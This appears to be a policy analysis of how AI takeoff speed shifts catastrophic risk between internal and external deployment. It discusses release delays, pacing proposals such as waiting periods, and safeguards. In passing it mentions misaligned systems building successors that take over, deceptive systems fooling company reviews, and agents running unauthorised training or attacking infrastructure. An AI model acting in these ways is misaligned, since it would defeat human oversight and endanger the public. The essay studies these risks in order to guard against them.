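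Optimism about alignment is less closely tied to views on where risk lies than one might expect. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he said he had made the number up. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic in 2008, when he wrote that specifying an AI's goals correctly would take extraordinary insight and precision. Someone that pessimistic who also expects a fast takeoff has good reason to focus on the project that builds the first very powerful system.

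Someone who is optimistic about alignment can worry less about the goals of an internally deployed system, but still has to worry about coups, which work best with obedient AI, and about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require misaligned systems. This optimism is therefore a reason to think one internal danger is less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk comes mainly from internal or external deployment.

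### Whether the threat comes first

The threat that worries a writer could also influence the takeoff that writer describes. Someone who wants to isolate one danger may choose the speed that makes it easiest to see. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe incremental progress to show that people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Readers can easily mistake such an assumption for a forecast, and the writer may come to treat it as one.

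Hanson suspected that drama also influenced people's forecasts. He compared the fast scenario to a ring of power that makes whoever grabs it first invincible, and warned that people overestimate how likely dramatic stories are. Yudkowsky denied imagining a final battle between good and evil. He found the drama in working on a problem where every idea he had was likely to be wrong. A frightening forecast can still be correct, and neither man could show that the other had chosen his forecast to suit his fears.

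Some people infer takeoff speed from where AI systems are deployed. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that companies using very advanced systems only internally would be a sign of a fast takeoff. That forecaster also sees internal deployment as a possible result of takeoff speed.

A person's workplace may influence both views. In the same interviews, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher with experience of such a company attributed the difference to watching progress from the inside, where sceptical arguments had repeatedly proved false. A PhD student said that academics who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like crackpots. Participants also said that strong believers often leave universities to join AI companies. If people at these companies also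 think more about internal deployment because they see it every day, the two views could be correlated without either causing the other.

Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 participants are the closest thing to survey evidence on this question, but they don't compare the takeoff each person expected with where that person saw the most risk. Participants who expected internal deployment were more likely to worry about oversight, but that finding concerns where AI is deployed, not how fast takeoff happens. The abstract also reports a higher share expecting internal deployment than the results do, giving 17 of the 25 participants rather than half of those who gave a clear answer.

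The participants' fears don't fit the simple pattern well, either. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that progress would outpace society's ability to understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. Many of these researchers seem to think automated research would speed up every danger, including those in external deployment.

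The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Even a direct comparison would therefore have been weak evidence. Suppose seven of ten people who expected a fast takeoff had placed the main risk inside companies, compared with three of ten who expected a slow one. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 18% of the time. A useful survey would need far more people and separate questions about speed, location and the threat each person had in mind. Without one, the evidence for a link between views on takeoff and views on risk comes from the arguments that people have chosen to publish.

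## Choosing safeguards when takeoff speed is unknown

Governments and companies have to choose safeguards before they know whether takeoff will be fast or slow. The clearest evidence of a fast takeoff would be the takeoff itself, and by then it could be too late to choose safeguards that suit it. But governments and companies can work out how likely a fast takeoff must be for internal deployment to carry more of the risk, and which safeguards are worth having in either case.

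### How likely a fast takeoff has to be

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fast takeoff would bring an 8% chance of a catastrophe from internal deployment and a 2% chance of one from external deployment. In a slow takeoff, the chances would be 1% and 4%. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the overall risks in percentage points are:

internal risk = 8p + 1 × (1−p) = 1 + 7p

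external risk = 2p + 4 × (1−p) = 4 − 2p

The internal and external risks are equal when p, the probability of a fast takeoff, is one third. If p is higher, internal deployment carries more of the risk. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance would get an internal risk of 4.5% and an external risk of 3%. Someone who gives it a 10% chance would get an internal risk of 1.7% and an external risk of 3.8%.

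If the internal risk in a slow takeoff is 3% instead of 1%, perhaps because thieves and rogue employees can do a lot of harm at any speed, the threshold falls from one third to one seventh, or about 14%. Davidson estimated the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at 25% or 10%, depending on which tasks he counted. External risk is larger at both probabilities under the original threshold, but under the lower one it is larger only at 10%, and internal risk is larger at 25%. A small change in a guess about slow takeoff can therefore change which risk is larger, even if the estimate of takeoff speed stays the same.

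In general, the threshold is a / (a + b), where a is how much external risk exceeds internal risk in a slow takeoff, and b is how much internal risk exceeds external risk in a fast one. In the original example, this is 3 / (3 + 6), or 1/3. A threshold exists only if a and b are both positive. If internal risk in that example were above 4% even in a slow takeoff, it would be the larger risk for any value of p.

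### Counting each catastrophe once

The example assigns every catastrophe to one kind of deployment, but some would begin inside a company and end outside it. In the two-step argument, an internal system builds a misaligned successor, which takes over after its release. Suppose this accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points of internal risk in a fast takeoff. Someone who worries about both steps might also add those 5 points to the external risk. Internal risk would then be 8% and external risk 7%, for a total of 15%, although the chance of a catastrophe is still 10%.

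Counting each catastrophe where the harm happens avoids the duplication, but it gives an internal risk of 3% and an external risk of 7%. External risk would then be larger at every value of p, even though nobody had changed their mind about what might happen. Counting by the point of no return is more useful for choosing safeguards because a safeguard has to work before that point.

Adding up what each safeguard achieves can also double-count takeovers that more than one would stop. If a review inside the company and a test before release would each stop half of these takeovers, together they would stop three quarters if they failed independently, but only half if the same deceptive systems fooled both.

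Even a correct count doesn't show where a safeguard would do the most good. Suppose that delaying public releases cuts external risk by a quarter but raises internal risk by a tenth, because outsiders learn less about what the company is using. With the original numbers and p at 50%, internal risk is larger, but the delay is still worthwhile because it adds 0.45 points to internal risk and takes 0.75 points off external risk. It does more harm than good only if p is above three quarters. If the delay instead raised internal risk by a quarter, that threshold would fall to one third. Nobody has measured either effect, and the debate about when to release models is largely about their relative size.

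### Delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that delays probably raise internal risk a lot. A public release makes society more aware of what AI can do, gives more people access to its power, and lets outside researchers use the model for safety work. It might also help people work out what is true or reach agreements. The piece tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because a model at that level doesn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

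The same worry applies to laws that require safety assessments before release, such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The author thinks such policies may do more harm than good, but is far from confident. Legal liability might also delay releases without affecting internal use. The reasoning is that internal use causes no direct harm, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample.

Misuse is a harder problem for this view. The author concedes that the best protection might be never to release a model at the frontier, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. But this would be expensive and take discipline, and if a much better model reached the public anyway, society would be less prepared for it. The best protection may also differ by field. A model can refuse dangerous questions about biology without hurting defenders much, whereas people who defend computer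 networks need many of the same skills as attackers. This favours releasing a model with some abilities blocked over delaying the whole model.

Releasing a model also helps rivals with their research, which the author says may plausibly be the biggest drawback of release. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but doesn't estimate either.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule similar to the AI Futures author's idea of releasing models before using them for AI research. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days, so the public would always have access to the model doing the research. However, a company impatient to start could release a model before its safeguards against misuse were ready. Internal use also helps a company assess a model's alignment,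 although the AI Futures author would prefer that it begin with lower-stakes work than AI research. The same author adds that a model too dangerous to release or use internally may also be too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it.

Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. The proposal covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. The case for holding models back is strongest for biological weapons, because nobody can recall a virus once it is released. A power to block only public releases would not address the danger from AI-accelerated development, because the developer could keep using the model for research.

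Holding a model back also reduces a company's lead over its rivals. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that withholding Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company under more commercial pressure might not accept that loss without a law that applied to its rivals too.

Anthropic has since slowed some internal work as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that by the end of November 2026 the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushed back the full internal deployment of one, and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. This is closer to what the AI Futures author recommends than delaying release alone, but the internal-public gap will still grow if the pause on releases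 sets the public back more than the other delays set back the company.

### Whether starting sooner makes takeoff slower

OpenAI's leaders have suggested trying to influence takeoff speed. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a forum post that sets out the best case its two writers can find for this view, though they don't fully accept it.

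A slow takeoff gives safety research and regulation more time to keep up. The argument for starting takeoff early is that this makes a slow one more likely. Only a few companies lead the field now, and most take the risks seriously, so they may find it easier to agree on a slowdown than a larger group would later. Waiting could also create a compute overhang, a stock of chips that a new method could use all at once. If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a one-year halt to research, the next advance would have more than three times as much computing power available.

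Starting early means giving up time before takeoff, so the argument also depends on time during takeoff being more valuable. During takeoff, safety researchers can study powerful systems directly, and governments tend to regulate what they can see. One commenter guesses, without giving evidence, that a pause today would gain six months now but lose three months later. On those figures, a pause does harm if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter, also without giving evidence, thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research.

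The most direct criticism is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology. In reply, another commenter imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and fast takeoff is possible, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is easier, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is therefore 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they don't. But almost all of the benefit comes from the assumed rise to 50%. If speeding up raised the chance only to 6%, both policies would average 3%.

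Even if the argument is right, it supports speed only until takeoff begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If AI has started to accelerate its own development, as he believes, this is the valuable time that starting early was supposed to provide, and companies should try to prolong it.

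### Slowing automated research

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

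Amodei wants independent evaluators inside each leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace AI. Neither is proposing a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against one on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

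His November essay proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop a more capable one. If a generation of models takes a year at today's pace, a 60-day wait would lengthen that by at most a sixth. At ten times the pace, a generation would take about 36 days, and the same wait could make it more than two and a half times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly if takeoff is slow, but could slow it a great deal if takeoff is fast. The proposal also partly answers sceptics such as Mark Riedl, a computing professor whom Scientific American quotes dismissing the "hype train" around self-improving AI. If AI adds little to research, keeping a new model out of it for two months won't slow research much.

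But a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted delayed it by 37 days. Both delays fall far short of the year or two Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. These results come from a single takeoff model, but the delays are small because the company's previous AI is only slightly worse than its new one, and that reason doesn't depend on the takeoff model's details.

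In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per generation absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. Even if the danger he fears came six generations after runaway self-improvement began, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

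Enforcement is another weakness. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its wait, and decides for itself which research qualifies. Evaluators inside the company could check this, but Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving them the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid. A shared measure of progress might help. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed measuring pacing by models' perplexity after their main training, and has published how its own models have improved on this over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. This measure would miss improvements from later training.

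Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They also want governments to work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs, and to require companies to run some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. But a government might use these powers to slow every company except one it favoured, which would increase the risk of a coup.

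Any such limit needs a point at which it starts to apply. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) count most of a company's research as automated when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. By then, they want staff to understand how the company trains and tests its models, and not to rely on AI to judge the safety evidence unless there is good reason to trust that AI. They also want the company to be able to detect agents that use its chips for unauthorised training runs.

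Anthropic may already be close to this point. METR's central estimates imply that losing AI would slow the company by at least 40%. Losing half its staff might slow it less than that, because research also depends on computing power, but METR's range is too wide to be sure.

### Resilience and human influence

In a slow takeoff, society has time to build defences that take years. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends stockpiling protective equipment and finding ways to suppress the airborne spread of disease. For cybersecurity, it recommends hardening the software that the internet runs on and replacing old systems in critical infrastructure. These measures work against unidentified attackers and against attackers using stolen or open-weight models. Anthropic acknowledges that the equivalent plans for loss of control and automated research are less developed.

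Efforts to protect human influence also have to start early, while people still have bargaining power. In the earlier tax example, citizens would do better to secure a legal claim to part of the AI-run firms' profits before they lose their wages. Chan and colleagues propose that governments tell the public how they have instructed their AI systems to behave, and that these systems follow the law. Citizens should also have AI good enough to help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Long delays in public release conflict with this, because a citizen with last year's model might not be able to check what a ministry is doing with this year's.

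Some preparations for a fast takeoff could make gradual disempowerment worse. Chan and colleagues want governments to bring AI safely into policymaking so that they can respond faster. Officials without AI might be unable to keep up with a fast takeoff, but in a slow one the same systems could leave ministers unable to govern without them. Governments could reduce this danger if they used AI to prepare options but trained officials to make the decisions themselves, including in exercises with the AI switched off. The exercises would take time and money whatever the takeoff speed, but they would also help if a misaligned system had to be shut down suddenly.

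### Measures that help at any speed

Chan and colleagues wrote their proposals for an intelligence explosion, but several would be useful without one:

| Proposal | Use in a fast takeoff | Use in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast software is improving | Warning while governments can still act | Evidence that drastic limits are unnecessary |
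| Independent tests before internal deployment | A chance to find misalignment before a system builds its successor | A chance to find systems that could attack outsiders |
| Emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control | Plans that officials would have no time to write later | Time to rehearse and improve the plans |
| Sharing reports of AI incidents between countries | Less reason to attack a rival on suspicion | Lessons from small failures |

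Reports are probably the most cost-effective option, because they also reduce the uncertainty that makes the other choices hard. If they showed that adding AI researchers hardly helped without more chips, governments could lower their estimate of p and spend more on external safeguards. Waiting for perfect reports before adopting any other safeguards would be a mistake, though, because the evidence might become clear only after progress had accelerated.

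Clymer and colleagues want companies to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, including risks from systems used internally. Governments would also need the legal power to act on these warnings.

Strong security for model weights is also useful at any takeoff speed. Clymer and colleagues add that in a fast takeoff a stolen model might keep improving itself, so a theft could become much more dangerous months later. Protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take years.

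Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A company that began preparing on the first day of a three-year takeoff could have them ready for the final year. If the takeoff lasted only one year, the company would have only the practices it had started preparing well before the takeoff.
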